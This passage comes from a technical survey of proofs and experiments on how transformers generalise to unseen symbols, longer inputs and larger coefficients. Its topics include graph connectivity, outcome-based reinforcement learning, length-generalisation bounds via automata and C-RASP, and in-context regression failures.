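training sequences for the gradient steps on the attention and value matrices respectively. With 16 tokens, 2 triggers and lengths from 3 to 8, the expressions are about 6,000 and 38 million. In an experiment with these settings, 8,192 sequences were enough for the induction mechanism to dominate, so the theorem's requirement is probably far from tight. The expressions also show that diversity has a cost. For $K$ equally likely lengths, $(\sum_\ell\sqrt{q_\ell})^2$ equals $K$, so more varied data require a larger sample.

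Longer sequences reduce $R$ but take more computation. Assuming that computation grows with $\ell^2$, Kawata and colleagues find the distribution that brings $R$ down to $1/m$ with the least computation. It uses the lengths from 1 to $m$, with probabilities proportional to $\ell$. For $m=4$, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the average of $\ell^2$ is 10. A uniform distribution starting at length 1 would have to extend to length 31 to reach the same ratio, and its average of $\ell^2$ would be 336.

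In experiments with lengths between 3 and 15, accuracy on unevenly spaced sequences tended to rise as the range of training lengths grew, and more trigger tokens made the task harder. In many of the errors, the model output the token at the position that would have been correct with even spacing. The theorem covers only one gradient step for each matrix, and the model's input already includes the identity of the previous token. But a three-layer transformer without these simplifications, trained with the standard AdamW optimiser, showed the same trend with a more gradual transition.

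### Training graphs that the model can solve

More varied training data can also make training worse if it includes examples beyond the model's capacity. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) train transformers to decide which pairs of nodes in a graph are connected by a path. Their theory uses a simplified transformer with ReLU attention, where each layer keeps earlier results and appends new ones.

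An adjacency matrix $A$ records which nodes are neighbours. If each node also counts as its own neighbour, then $A^k$ has a positive entry exactly when a path of at most $k$ steps connects the two nodes. An attention layer multiplies three copies of its input, so it can turn $A$ into $A^3$, and the next layer can turn $A^3$ into $A^9$. A graph's diameter here is the longest shortest path within any connected part. With $L$ layers, suitable weights solve every graph of diameter at most $3^L$. Ye and colleagues also prove that no nonnegative weights solve every graph of diameter $3^L+1$ if the graphs can have enough nodes.

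If the weights treat all nodes alike and are nonnegative, they split into two parts. One part combines information only along edges and computes powers of $A$. The other does not use edges between the nodes in question and computes totals based on each node's degree, which is its number of neighbours. In many random graphs, two nodes of high degree are likely to be connected, so degree is a useful heuristic. It fails on two separate groups of ten nodes in which every node is joined to all others in its group, because every node has a high degree but no path connects the groups.

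The training graphs determine whether training strengthens the powers of $A$ or the degree heuristic. When two connected nodes are more than $3^L$ steps apart, powers of $A$ give the pair a score of zero and only the heuristic can raise it, so these pairs strengthen the heuristic. Disconnected graphs weaken it, because it connects nodes that should be separate. Ye and colleagues prove that training removes the heuristic when the penalty from disconnected graphs outweighs the reward from connected ones. Restricting the training graphs to diameters of at most $3^L$ makes this more likely, but enough of the graphs must also be disconnected.

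The theorem concerns the population loss over random graphs, and its loss function is unusually strict because a connected pair with a score of zero has infinite loss. So if even a tiny fraction of training graphs exceed the model's capacity, the best weights must include some of the heuristic. In experiments, a small share of such graphs did no harm, because the part that computes powers of $A$ still dominated.

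A standard two-layer transformer trained on random graphs with 20 nodes was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. On graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, it almost never classified all pairs correctly, although their diameter of 9 is within the model's capacity of $3^2$. When Ye and colleagues trained the same architecture only on graphs of diameter at most 9, it generalised to the chains. The training set also needs graphs with diameters near the capacity. Simplified one-layer models, whose capacity is 3, failed on longer chains when trained only on graphs of diameter up to 2.

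### Simple examples in reinforcement learning

A related requirement appears when training rewards only the final answer. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task with two chains of $n$ nodes each. The model starts at a given node and generates further nodes until it reaches the end of either chain. The reward is 1 if it ends on the chain where it started, and 0 otherwise. Moving forward one node at a time always earns the reward, but the model gets no reward for individual steps.

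The $s$-simplicity mass is the fraction of training examples that start within $s$ steps of the end. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that if this fraction is a positive number $c$ for a fixed $s$, a one-layer linear transformer learns to move forward. After a training time of order

$$\frac{n^2}{c\,\varepsilon^2},$$

each step is correct with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, for every starting position, including positions that never occur in training. The chain length $n$ stays the same. For a long chain, $\varepsilon$ has to be small. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the guaranteed probability of making 100 correct steps in a row is only 37%.

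If every training example starts at least a fixed fraction of $n$ steps from the end, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with $n$. At first the model often jumps between the chains, and after a jump it is equally likely to reach either end, so the reward doesn't depend on whether the earlier steps were good. If the model has a 10% chance of jumping at each step, it avoids jumping in 35% of 10-step answers but in only about 0.003% of 100-step answers.

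The positive theorem also requires training data without examples of intermediate difficulty, although Ran-Milo and colleagues found in experiments that these do no harm. Both theorems assume exact expected gradients, so they don't establish how many training examples are needed. The model must begin with some preference for moving forward, which represents earlier training.

Experiments with larger models support the main prediction. Ran-Milo and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of arithmetic equations and tested it on problems of complexity 15.

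| Complexity of training problems | Accuracy at complexity 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15, equally often | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10, equally often | 91.6% |

The model trained on complexities 1 to 10 did far better than the one trained on the test distribution. Another comparison separated the effect of simplicity from that of variety by keeping the number of complexity levels and the share of the hardest problems the same. Including simple problems still improved accuracy substantially. But training only on very simple problems failed, so the most useful mixture is still unknown.

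### Forty examples for ten-bit addition

Choosing the training examples by hand can remove the need for a sampling assumption. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) does this for binary addition. Its training set consists of local rules, such as how to combine two bits in the same position or pass on a carry. Adding two ten-bit numbers requires 40 training examples, although there are about a million possible pairs.

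The network applies the rules repeatedly. At each step it matches every part of its current input against the training examples, combines the results and rounds them to binary values. The process finishes within 20 steps for ten-bit numbers. The encoding makes the training examples orthogonal, which limits interference between the rules.

Back de Luca and colleagues prove that a large enough ensemble of networks can perform addition exactly with high probability. The probability is over the random starting weights, not the choice of data. They prove similar results for multiplication and for a single instruction from which any computer program can be built.

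The theorem applies to two-layer feedforward networks of infinite width, not to transformers. It also depends heavily on the encoding and the repetition, because the designer has already split the algorithm into rules and marked where each one applies. A transformer trained on ordinary sums would have to learn this structure itself. Training on every string up to a certain length also avoids random sampling, and it doesn't require anyone to know the rules in advance.

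### Checking a given dataset

The conditions differ in how much a user can verify and in what the theorems assume about the origin of the data.

| Condition | What to compute from the data | Assumption about the data |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of symbols | How often the commonest symbol occurs in each template | $n$ independent strings, which training may reuse |
| Max-sum ratio | Frequencies of the spacings between triggers | Independent sequences, with separate samples for the two steps |
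| Graph diameter | Diameter of every training graph and the number of layers | Population loss over random graphs |
| Simplicity mass | Share of examples a few steps from the answer | Exact expected gradients |
| Local rules for addition | Whether all the rules are present | None, because the designer chooses the examples |

Computing these quantities doesn't always show whether the guarantee applies. A dataset with two triggers and a max-sum ratio of 0.27 may be on either side of the threshold, because the theorem gives only the threshold's order of magnitude. Similarly, the effect of $\rho$ on the error depends on an unknown constant. All five conditions also require knowledge of the task's structure, and few people could say which parts of a web page are templates or how many steps each sentence is from its answer.

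For unseen symbols, a direct test can replace the unknown constant. In the infinite-width model of Boix-Adserà and colleagues, exchanging two symbols everywhere leaves all similarities between strings unchanged. If neither symbol occurs in the training set or the templates, the exchange also leaves the training data unchanged, so the model's output must stay the same. The model therefore gives the same output for QQ as for any other pair of identical unseen symbols. One test string per template is enough to check all strings that contain only unseen symbols in place of wildcards, whatever process produced the training set. A finite-width transformer assigns a different random vector to each new symbol, so the result of one test applies only approximately to other unseen symbols.

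## Agreement on short inputs as a guarantee for long ones

Some proofs show that a model that is correct on every string up to a certain length is also correct on all longer strings. This guarantee holds for every test distribution. Such proofs exist when the target rule and the learned model both belong to a restricted class. The training length they require can be very large, and for one natural class of programs no algorithm can calculate it. The proofs also assume an idealised learner, and nobody has proved that gradient descent behaves like one.

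### Two rules that differ at length N + 1

Consider strings of the symbols $a$ and $b$. Rule $f$ accepts every string, and rule $g$ accepts exactly the strings with at most $N$ copies of $a$. The two rules agree on every string of length up to $N$, but $f$ accepts a string of $N+1$ copies of $a$ and $g$ rejects it. With $N = 50$, a training set of all $2.3\times10^{15}$ strings of length up to 50 fits both rules.

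A limit on memory excludes $g$ when $N$ is large. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and stores only which of $c$ states it is in. Rule $f$ needs one state, while rule $g$ needs $N+2$ because it has to count from 0 to $N$ and record whether the count has gone higher. If the target and the learned rule can each have at most 10 states, neither can be $g$ for any $N$ above 8.

This limit also gives a general guarantee. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, state that two automata with at most $c$ states each agree on all strings if they agree on those of length up to $2c-2$. To see why, we can pool the states of both automata and group together states that accept the same strings up to a given length. At length 0, there are at most two groups, accepting and non-accepting states. Each time the length increases by one, either at least one group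 splits or nothing changes, and once nothing changes, longer strings can't split any group either. The pool has at most $2c$ states and therefore at most $2c$ groups, so all splitting ends by length $2c-2$.

The learner in this theorem, which Chen and colleagues call the minimum-complexity interpolator, tries the possible rules from simplest to most complex and returns the first that fits all the training data. They prove that no learner can succeed with shorter training strings in the worst case. For a target with 10 states, the learner needs all 524,287 strings up to length 18, and for 20 states it needs about 550 billion strings.

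### Limit transformers and C-RASP

Transformers do not fit this scheme directly, because many of them learn a separate vector for each position, and training on short strings never adjusts the vectors for later positions. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with the limit transformer, a theoretical model with unlimited context and fixed-precision parameters. Its attention scores can include an extra term that depends on the positions of the two tokens.

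The theorem requires the position vectors to repeat with some period $\Delta$, and the extra term to depend only on the distance between tokens and be zero beyond some distance $\tau$. A rule that treats position 1,000 specially, for example, does not meet these requirements.

The idealised learner works with a sequence of ordinary transformers $T_1, T_2, \dots$, where $T_n$ has room for $n$ tokens. Let $U_n$ be the set of permitted transformers that match the target on all inputs up to length $n/2$. The learner chooses one that is almost as simple as possible:

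$$\mathcal R(T_n) \le \frac1n + \inf_{T\in U_n}\mathcal R(T).$$

The penalty $\mathcal R$ grows with the number of layers and heads, the precision, the size of the weights and the strength of attention between positions. If a limit transformer with both restrictions can express the target, there is a length $N_0$ such that every $T_n$ with $n > N_0$ is correct on all inputs up to length $n$. This holds because the penalty limits the learner to finitely many algorithms, and each incorrect one eventually makes an error on a training string. The proof gives no value for $N_0$, so the guarantee is asymptotic.

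To determine which tasks qualify, Huang and colleagues used C-RASP, a programming language that Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024. Its programs count earlier positions and compare the counts. Huang and colleagues added operations for nearby and periodic positions, and proved that a limit transformer with both restrictions can run every program in the extended language. The following program checks whether a string contains $ab$. The columns on the right show its values on the string $baab$.

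| Line | Operation at position $i$ | $b$ | $a$ | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Count the $a$'s at position $i-1$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Is line 1 at least 1? | no | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | Is the symbol $b$, and line 2 true? | no | no | no | yes |
| 4 | Count the positions up to $i$ where line 3 is true | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Is line 4 at least 1? | no | no | no | yes |

The program accepts the string because line 5 is true at the last position.

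C-RASP can also check whether a string has more $a$'s than $b$'s, or whether its brackets balance. It can't express parity, which asks whether the number of $a$'s is even, or find the last symbol that isn't a blank. A limit transformer with both restrictions can't copy arbitrary strings or add numbers of arbitrary length. Huang and colleagues prove this by showing that when the first half of an input has $N$ symbols, the second half can receive only a number of bits about it proportional to $\log N$. Checking that two halves of 1,000 binary symbols each are identical takes 1,000 bits, while $\log_2 1{,}000$ is about 10.

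In experiments, transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols generalised to strings of up to 150 on the 13 of 17 formal languages that had a C-RASP program. They failed on the other four. The theory doesn't fully explain these failures, because the theorem doesn't rule out length generalisation on tasks that limit transformers can't express.

### Bounds on the training length

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, replaced the unknown threshold with explicit bounds. Let $f$ and $g$ be one-layer limit transformers with the same restrictions, one representing the target and the other the learned model. If their outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every string up to length $N$, they differ by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$ on all strings, for some

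$$N = O\!\left(\max\left\{2^{p/\gamma},\; \frac{\Lambda^2\Delta^7|\Sigma|^6\tau^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}\right).$$

Here $p$ is the precision in bits, $|\Sigma|$ is the number of symbols, and $\Lambda$ is a measure of the size of the weights. The margin $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between two different attention scores that a token can assign.

The proof replaces any long string with a short one on which each transformer behaves almost as it does on the long one. Limit transformers multiply attention scores by the logarithm of the string length $n$, so a token whose score is $\gamma$ below the highest gets $n^{-\gamma}$ times the weight of a top-scoring token. Once $n$ reaches $2^{p/\gamma}$, this weight rounds to zero. The output then depends only on the proportions of the tokens that tie for the highest score, and a shorter string can have nearly the same proportions.

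With 8 bits of precision, the first term is 256 for a margin of 1 and about 4.3 billion for a margin of 1/4. Doubling the vocabulary multiplies the second term by 64, and doubling the period multiplies it by 128. The bound uses the smaller margin of the two transformers, so it requires assumptions about the learned model as well as the target. Izzo and colleagues note that the rounding can take effect at much shorter lengths.

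This worst-case theorem needs no data distribution, but it requires a small error on every short string. A second theorem requires only a small average error, so it has to specify a distribution over strings. The tokens of each string are drawn independently, with token probabilities that themselves follow a Dirichlet distribution. If the average error is at most $\varepsilon$ at every length up to the threshold, it is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ at every length.

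With all Dirichlet parameters equal to 1, the threshold grows like $\varepsilon^{-4}$ instead of $\varepsilon^{-2}$, up to logarithmic factors. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the threshold is $10^8$ instead of $10^4$, before constants, and the guaranteed error is of order 0.1 instead of 0.01. The constants include a factor of $16^{|\Sigma|}$, which is about $10^{12}$ for ten symbols. Izzo and colleagues point out that an average-error theorem needs some assumption about the data. If strings beyond some length contain only symbols that never occur in shorter ones, agreement on the shorter strings gives no information about the longer ones.

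For two layers, the bound covers a narrower class of transformers and allows infinite precision. The required training length can grow exponentially with a power of the first layer's weights. In one example, the model has to find every earlier occurrence of the last $k$ tokens and predict what usually follows. A training length of $\varepsilon^{-\Theta(k^2)}$ is enough for this task, by a heuristic argument.

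Izzo and colleagues also trained one- and two-layer transformers on tasks of this kind. As the test strings grew longer, the error levelled off. Longer training strings lowered this plateau, and more complex tasks raised it. These results agree with the direction of the bounds but don't test their exponents.

### Training lengths that no algorithm can calculate

Chen and colleagues had already bounded the training length needed for some shallow C-RASP programs without operations for nearby or periodic positions. For programs of depth one, in which no count refers to another count, training strings of length $O(T^2)$ suffice, where $T$ is the largest constant in the program. For a restricted class of depth-two programs, the bound is $T^{O(K)}$, where $K$ is the number of attention heads.

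They also proved that a class of rules has a computable bound exactly when an algorithm can decide whether two descriptions define the same rule. Given such a bound, one can decide whether two rules are the same by testing them on all strings up to that length. Conversely, given an algorithm that decides equality, one can list all pairs of different rules up to a given size and search for the shortest string that separates each pair. The length of the longest of these strings is the bound.

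Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues used this equivalence in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) to prove that no computable bound exists for C-RASP programs of depth two. They turned any polynomial equation in whole numbers into a program that accepts a string only if its symbol counts solve the equation. The program accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution. No algorithm can decide for every equation whether it has a solution (the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem), so no algorithm can decide whether a program is equivalent to one that rejects everything.

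A sufficient training length still exists for every program size, because there are only finitely many programs of that size. As program size increases, this length grows faster than any computable function. It is a worst case over all programs, though, so a particular task can still have a short sufficient length.

The two-layer bound of Izzo and colleagues is consistent with this. It guarantees only that two outputs are close, while a C-RASP program gives a yes-or-no answer that can depend on one symbol in a very long string.

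Yang and colleagues obtain a computable bound by restricting the programs to positive coefficients. A program can then compare counts with constants but not with each other, so it can check for at least five $a$'s but not for more $a$'s than $b$'s. The restricted language, C-RASP$_+$, has the same expressive power as transformers with fixed precision. The required training length is exponential in the size of the program, which is unavoidable in the worst case. For rule $g$, a program needs only 20 bits to store an $N$ of about a million, but distinguishing that program from one that accepts everything takes a string of more than a million $a$'s.

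Training on all strings of exponential length would require a doubly exponential number of strings. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, reduce this number to a single exponential. They show that if two C-RASP$_+$ programs differ, they differ on some string with a short compressed description, such as "$a$ repeated a million times, then $b$". To prove this, they translate a program into an automaton with counters, remove the loops from one of its runs, and put back only a small number of different loops, each repeated as often as necessary. A training set of strings with short descriptions is therefore enough, but some of those strings are still exponentially long.

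The new bound distinguishes tasks that the earlier theory treated alike. Checking for more than $k$ copies of $a$ takes a program of size $\log k$, so the bound on the number of training strings is polynomial in $k$. Checking that the number of $a$'s is even and at most $2k$ takes a program of size about $k$, so the bound is exponential in $k$. Zetzsche and colleagues found near-perfect length generalisation on the counting task and failure on the parity task at moderate $k$. The parity bound is compatible with this failure but doesn't prove that training must fail, because it is only an upper bound.

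Parity also shows why the target has to belong to the class. The full parity rule and the version capped at 50 $a$'s agree on all strings up to length 51. A learner restricted to C-RASP can fit all those strings with the capped version, but will then be wrong on a string of 52 $a$'s.

### A few long strings or many short ones

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) covers transformers with any number of layers, fixed precision and no position vectors. It takes into account both the number and length of the training strings. An automaton that never returns to a state it has left can reproduce any such transformer. For example, an automaton that checks for an $a$ followed later by a $b$ waits for an $a$, then for a $b$, and then stays in its final state. Parity doesn't have this form, because its automaton has to switch back and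 forth between two states.

Henry and colleagues build an automaton for a target transformer and a learned one that moves to a permanent "disagreement" state as soon as their outputs differ. Let $C$ be an upper bound on the number of moves in the automaton's longest chain of states. If the two transformers disagree on some long string, deleting every symbol that leaves the automaton's state unchanged gives a string of at most $C$ symbols that passes through the same states and also ends in disagreement. Two transformers that agree on all strings up to length $C$ therefore agree on all strings.

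This lemma is deterministic and requires no distribution, but $C$ can be enormous. One formula for $C$ contains the number of representable values raised to the power of the head dimension plus one. With 8-bit numbers and heads of dimension 64, that factor is about $10^{156}$. A second formula does not include the head dimension but grows quickly with the number of symbols.

When the training set is a random sample, the length of the strings also affects how informative each one is. Suppose that the learner fits $B$ strings drawn uniformly from all strings of up to $K$ symbols, with an alphabet of $s$ symbols. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its error rate on uniformly drawn strings of up to $M$ symbols, for every $M \ge K$, is at most

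$$\frac{s}{s-1}\cdot\frac{G}{B\,a_C(K)}, \qquad a_C(K) = \Pr\big(\mathrm{Bin}(K, 1/s) \ge C\big),$$

where $G$ depends on the sizes of the transformers and on $\delta$. In every state that the automaton can still leave, at least one of the $s$ symbols makes it move on. The number of moves in $K$ random symbols is therefore at least as large as the number of successes in $K$ trials with success probability $1/s$, unless the automaton reaches a final state first. So $a_C(K)$ is a lower bound on the share of strings of length $K$ that take it to a final state.

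With two symbols and $C = 10$, $a_C(K)$ is about 0.001 at $K = 10$ and 0.59 at $K = 20$. A sample of 1,000 strings of length 20 therefore gives a bound about 300 times smaller than 2,000 strings of length 10 do, although both samples contain up to 20,000 symbols. Doubling the length again to 40 and halving the sample to 500 strings makes the bound slightly larger. Henry and colleagues recommend a length of around $sC$.

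The joint bound assumes uniformly random strings in training and testing, though Henry and colleagues extend it to some other distributions. The bound is also weaker if attention can depend on position. For example, with two symbols and local attention windows of 4 tokens in 3 layers, the chance of one move in the proof falls from 1/2 to 1/8,192.

The experiments used transformers trained with Adam, a standard version of gradient descent, and tested them on strings five times as long as those in training. More complex targets required longer training strings and more of them, but using longer strings greatly reduced the number needed. The results include only runs that classified the whole training set correctly, as the theory requires, so they don't show how often training achieves this.

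### Limited capacity and new combinations

Ahuja and Mansouri (2024), in *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization*, limit the architecture itself and cover inputs that are vectors of real numbers. Besides longer sequences, they consider compositional generalisation, or correct behaviour on new combinations of familiar tokens. In their example, a model learns to multiply two numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ from training pairs that satisfy $|x_1-\tfrac12|+|x_2-\tfrac12|\le\tfrac12$. The value 0.9 appears in each position during training, but never in both at once. A model that generalises compositionally also multiplies 0.9 by 0.9 correctly.

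Ahuja and Mansouri prove that restricted versions of transformers, recurrent networks, state space models and deep sets generalise to longer inputs and to new combinations of tokens if the training distribution is diverse enough. The simplest case is a deep set, which computes $\rho\big(\sum_i \phi(x_i)\big)$ for two functions $\rho$ and $\phi$. Multiplication of positive numbers has this form, with the logarithm as $\phi$ and the exponential as $\rho$. They show that the learned $\phi$ is a linear transformation of the true one, so the same linear relation holds for sums of any length. The output function $\rho$ must also be simple enough that its values on short sums determine its values on long ones.

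These theorems place conditions only on a distribution's support, so they don't require a named distribution. But they assume unlimited training data and an architecture that can represent the target exactly. For less restricted architectures, Ahuja and Mansouri prove approximate length generalisation if the Lipschitz constant doesn't grow with the sequence length. The learner must then have a nearly optimal loss at each training length separately, and the paper describes its procedure for achieving this as computationally intractable.

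### How far trained transformers extend

In practice, transformers usually extend to a small multiple of their training length. For arithmetic, *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) cites extensions to 2 to 7 times the training length, even with special input formats and written intermediate steps. Yang and colleagues cite experiments by Nogueira and colleagues (2021) in which models with up to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but couldn't add 20-digit ones. After training on 30 digits, models could add 60-digit numbers, and more data beyond a certain point made little difference. The success at 60 digits isn't guaranteed, because no limit transformer can express addition across all lengths.

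The theory's predictions hold only partly for models pretrained on large amounts of text. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested the 2024 language models Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 on copying and retrieval. The theory predicts trouble copying strings with repeated tokens, but the models copied such strings of up to 50 tokens almost perfectly. When the models copied random filler text of about 500 tokens, errors began mainly where the theory predicts, after tokens with several possible successors in the text. The models also did poorly at finding the token next to the first occurrence of a given symbol, although the theory guarantees length generalisation on this task for the idealised learner. So the existence of a C-RASP program for a task doesn't mean that a pretrained model will do it well when prompted.

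Chain of thought alone doesn't remove the limits. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) prove in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that, with a finite alphabet and the same idealised learner, chain of thought extends guaranteed length generalisation only to problems that constant-depth circuits can solve.

### From the idealised learner to gradient descent

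The negative results apply to gradient descent as well as to idealised learners, because no optimiser can distinguish two rules that agree on all the training data. The positive results don't carry over in the same way, because they rely on the learner preferring simple rules. A real transformer can represent rule $g$ with $N = 50$, and $g$ fits all strings up to length 50 as well as $f$ does. The idealised learner prefers $f$ because $f$ is simpler, but no theorem shows that Adam does the same for multilayer transformers in general.

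Some indirect evidence suggests that training favours simple rules. Huang and colleagues argue that the standard random starting weights keep attention between positions small in wide networks, much as part of their penalty does. Henry and colleagues analyse a learner called Guess & Check, which draws random weights until they fit the training data. It favours simple rules because more settings of the weights produce them. In their experiments, the size of the learned transformer had little effect on how much data it needed, as one would expect if training prefers simple rules. Guess & Check and the learner that Huang and colleagues study both still fit every training example exactly.

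Unlike in ordinary training on short strings, Huang and colleagues also placed each training string at a random position in a longer context, so that training adjusted the vectors for all positions up to at least 150. Otherwise, the vectors for later positions would have kept their random starting values.

### Proving the learned rule correct

Papazov and colleagues train a small network and then prove that the rule it has learned is correct, rather than relying on the learner's inductive bias. The network is a controller, not a transformer. It moves over a grid of symbols, reading and writing one cell at a time. They train it on records of an expert program's actions, without the program's internal states. These records contain more information than the question and answer alone, so the results aren't directly comparable with those for transformers.

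Papazov and colleagues trained the controller on 25 records of binary additions of up to three digits, and it learned to add numbers of 5,000 digits, the longest they tested. A controller trained on multiplications of up to five digits could multiply numbers of 1,000 digits. The controller reads only one cell at a time, so longer numbers require more steps but no new rules. A controller with 4,335 parameters also learned from 75 records to execute other programs, including five that were not in its training data.

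These tests cover only a sample of long inputs. To cover all lengths, Papazov and colleagues converted trained networks into ordinary finite automata and proved that each automaton follows the expert's algorithm exactly. The result holds for every valid input, whatever distribution it comes from, and requires no assumption about how training works. But the proof applies to the extracted automata, and exactness for the networks themselves also depends on assumptions about numerical stability, which they support with measurements.

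## Where trained transformers fail the distribution-independent standard

In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) also judge ordinary transformers by whether they are correct on every valid input, using the simpler task of fitting a polynomial to noiseless examples. The transformers fall far short of this standard. Naim and colleagues attribute the failure to the final normalisation layer and the attention mechanism, but their experiments show that models without either part fail in much the same way.

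### Two definitions of in-context learning

Both definitions fix a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a class of functions $\mathcal F$, such as the polynomials of degree at most $n$. A prompt contains $p$ examples $(x_i, g(x_i))$ and a query $x$, and the model has to output $g(x)$.

In-distribution in-context learning requires an error below $\varepsilon$ when the function, the examples and the query all come from their training distributions. The prompt must contain enough examples to determine the function, which takes $n+1$ for a polynomial. Distribution-independent in-context learning requires

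$$\big|\hat f(x_1,g(x_1),\dots,x_p,g(x_p),x)-g(x)\big|<\varepsilon$$

for every $g$ in $\mathcal F$, every query in the domain of $g$, and every set of examples that determines $g$ uniquely within $\mathcal F$.

Least squares meets the second definition for linear functions, at least in exact arithmetic. Few approximate methods can meet it on an unbounded domain, because the tolerance is absolute. A predictor that is always 0.01% too high is off by 100 when the answer is a million. Looped linear models that are provably robust over a range of covariances also fail the definition as written, because their error is proportional to the size of the task vector. A relative tolerance would be a fairer test of such models.

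### Polynomials with larger coefficients

Naim and colleagues trained a separate GPT-style transformer, with 12 layers and 8 attention heads, for each polynomial degree from 1 to 6. They drew inputs and coefficients uniformly from $-1$ to 1 and generated new prompts at each of 500,000 training steps. At test time they kept the inputs the same but drew the coefficients from $-\sigma$ to $\sigma$. For degree 1, the average squared errors were as follows.

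| | $\sigma=1$ | $\sigma=2$ | $\sigma=5$ | $\sigma=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | $9\times10^{-6}$ | 0.04 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| Transformer, relative to always answering 0 | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Polynomial kernel regression | $2.2\times10^{-5}$ | $9.4\times10^{-5}$ | $6.7\times10^{-4}$ | 0.0023 |

Widening the coefficient range by a factor $\sigma$ has the same effect as multiplying every label by $\sigma$. Kernel regression is linear in the labels, so its squared error grows like $\sigma^2$, or about a hundredfold between $\sigma=1$ and $\sigma=10$, while the transformer's error grows about three millionfold. Naim and colleagues call this a cliff, which fits the thousandfold jump in relative error between $\sigma=1$ and $\sigma=2$, but the relative error rises gradually after that. The other degrees gave similar curves, with errors between 29 and 38 at $\sigma=10$.

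A model trained on inputs between 0 and 1 also failed on inputs between $-1$ and 0, which have the same range of magnitudes, so larger numbers aren't the only cause of failure.

Training on a wider range of data moved the failure to larger $\sigma$. With inputs and coefficients drawn from $-5$ to 5, the error at $\sigma=5$ fell from 4.29 to 0.03, but it reached 1.61 at $\sigma=10$. The wider range also made the model less accurate on small coefficients, raising the error at $\sigma=1$ to 0.01.

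In another experiment, the functions were random neural networks with ten inputs. The transformer's error, as a fraction of the error from always answering 0, was 0.23 on the training distribution and 0.77 when the inputs covered three times the range. This experiment fits the definition less closely, because 100 examples can't determine a network with 1,100 weights.

### Why a final normalisation layer bounds the output

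Most transformers normalise each token's hidden vector before computing the output from it. For a vector $z$ with $d$ entries, mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, layer normalisation returns

$$\mathrm{LN}(z)=\gamma\odot\frac{z-\mu\mathbf 1}{\sqrt{s^2+\epsilon_0}}+\beta,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\epsilon_0$ is a small positive constant. The squared length of the fraction is $d\,s^2/(s^2+\epsilon_0)$, which is never more than $d$. If a linear readout with weights $v$ and offset $c$ produces the prediction, then

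$$|\hat g(x)|\le \|v\|\big(\max_i|\gamma_i|\,\sqrt d+\|\beta\|\big)+|c| = B$$

for every possible prompt. A non-constant polynomial on an unbounded domain exceeds $B+\varepsilon$ somewhere, so the model can't satisfy the distribution-independent definition. Naim and colleagues prove this for any continuous readout, and also for RMSNorm, a variant that doesn't subtract the mean. Normalisation layers inside the network don't impose such a bound, because the residual connections carry unnormalised vectors past them.

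The theorem holds for any model size and any training data, but only when the model's output is a number read directly off a hidden vector. It doesn't apply to language models that write numbers digit by digit, since they can express numbers of any size, or to tasks with bounded answers. For example, the loop of Wu and colleagues normalises after every layer and still finds principal components, because the correct answer has length 1.

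The theorem doesn't explain why errors appear as early as $\sigma=2$, where no correct answer is larger than 4 in absolute value. The bound $B$ could be far above 4.

### Removing the bound

To test whether normalisation causes the collapse, Naim and colleagues trained an otherwise identical model without the final layer. This model still failed, as did most of their other variants.

| Model | $\sigma=1$ | $\sigma=2$ | $\sigma=5$ | $\sigma=10$ |
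|---|---|---|---|---|
| No final normalisation | $4.4\times10^{-6}$ | 0.025 | 5.11 | 35.98 |
| Linear attention in place of softmax | $9\times10^{-6}$ | 0.03 | 3.47 | 29.71 |
| Neither attention nor final normalisation | $7\times10^{-5}$ | 0.26 | 7.77 | 41.92 |
| Transformer features with built-in ridge regression | $7\times10^{-4}$ | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Deleting the layer from a model trained with it gave a much larger error, 434 at $\sigma=1$. This result is not very informative, because the readout had only ever received normalised vectors.

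Another test multiplied all the labels in a prompt by a factor and checked whether the predictions grew by the same factor, as those of least squares do. The transformers' predictions grew too slowly, with or without the final normalisation layer, so that layer alone doesn't explain the failure.

Rescaling each prompt's labels to a standard size, then scaling the prediction back, makes predictions grow with the labels. This raised the error at $\sigma=1$ to 0.10. The squared error then grows like $\sigma^2$, so it should be about 10 at $\sigma=10$, which is better than 27 but far from accurate.

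### Attention on a few examples

The other suspected cause is that attention concentrates on a few tokens, as it does by design in nearest-neighbour prediction. If one of $n$ tokens has a score at least $\Delta$ above all the others, its attention weight is at least $1/(1+(n-1)e^{-\Delta})$. With 81 tokens, this lower bound is 0.41 for $\Delta=4$ and 0.996 for $\Delta=10$.

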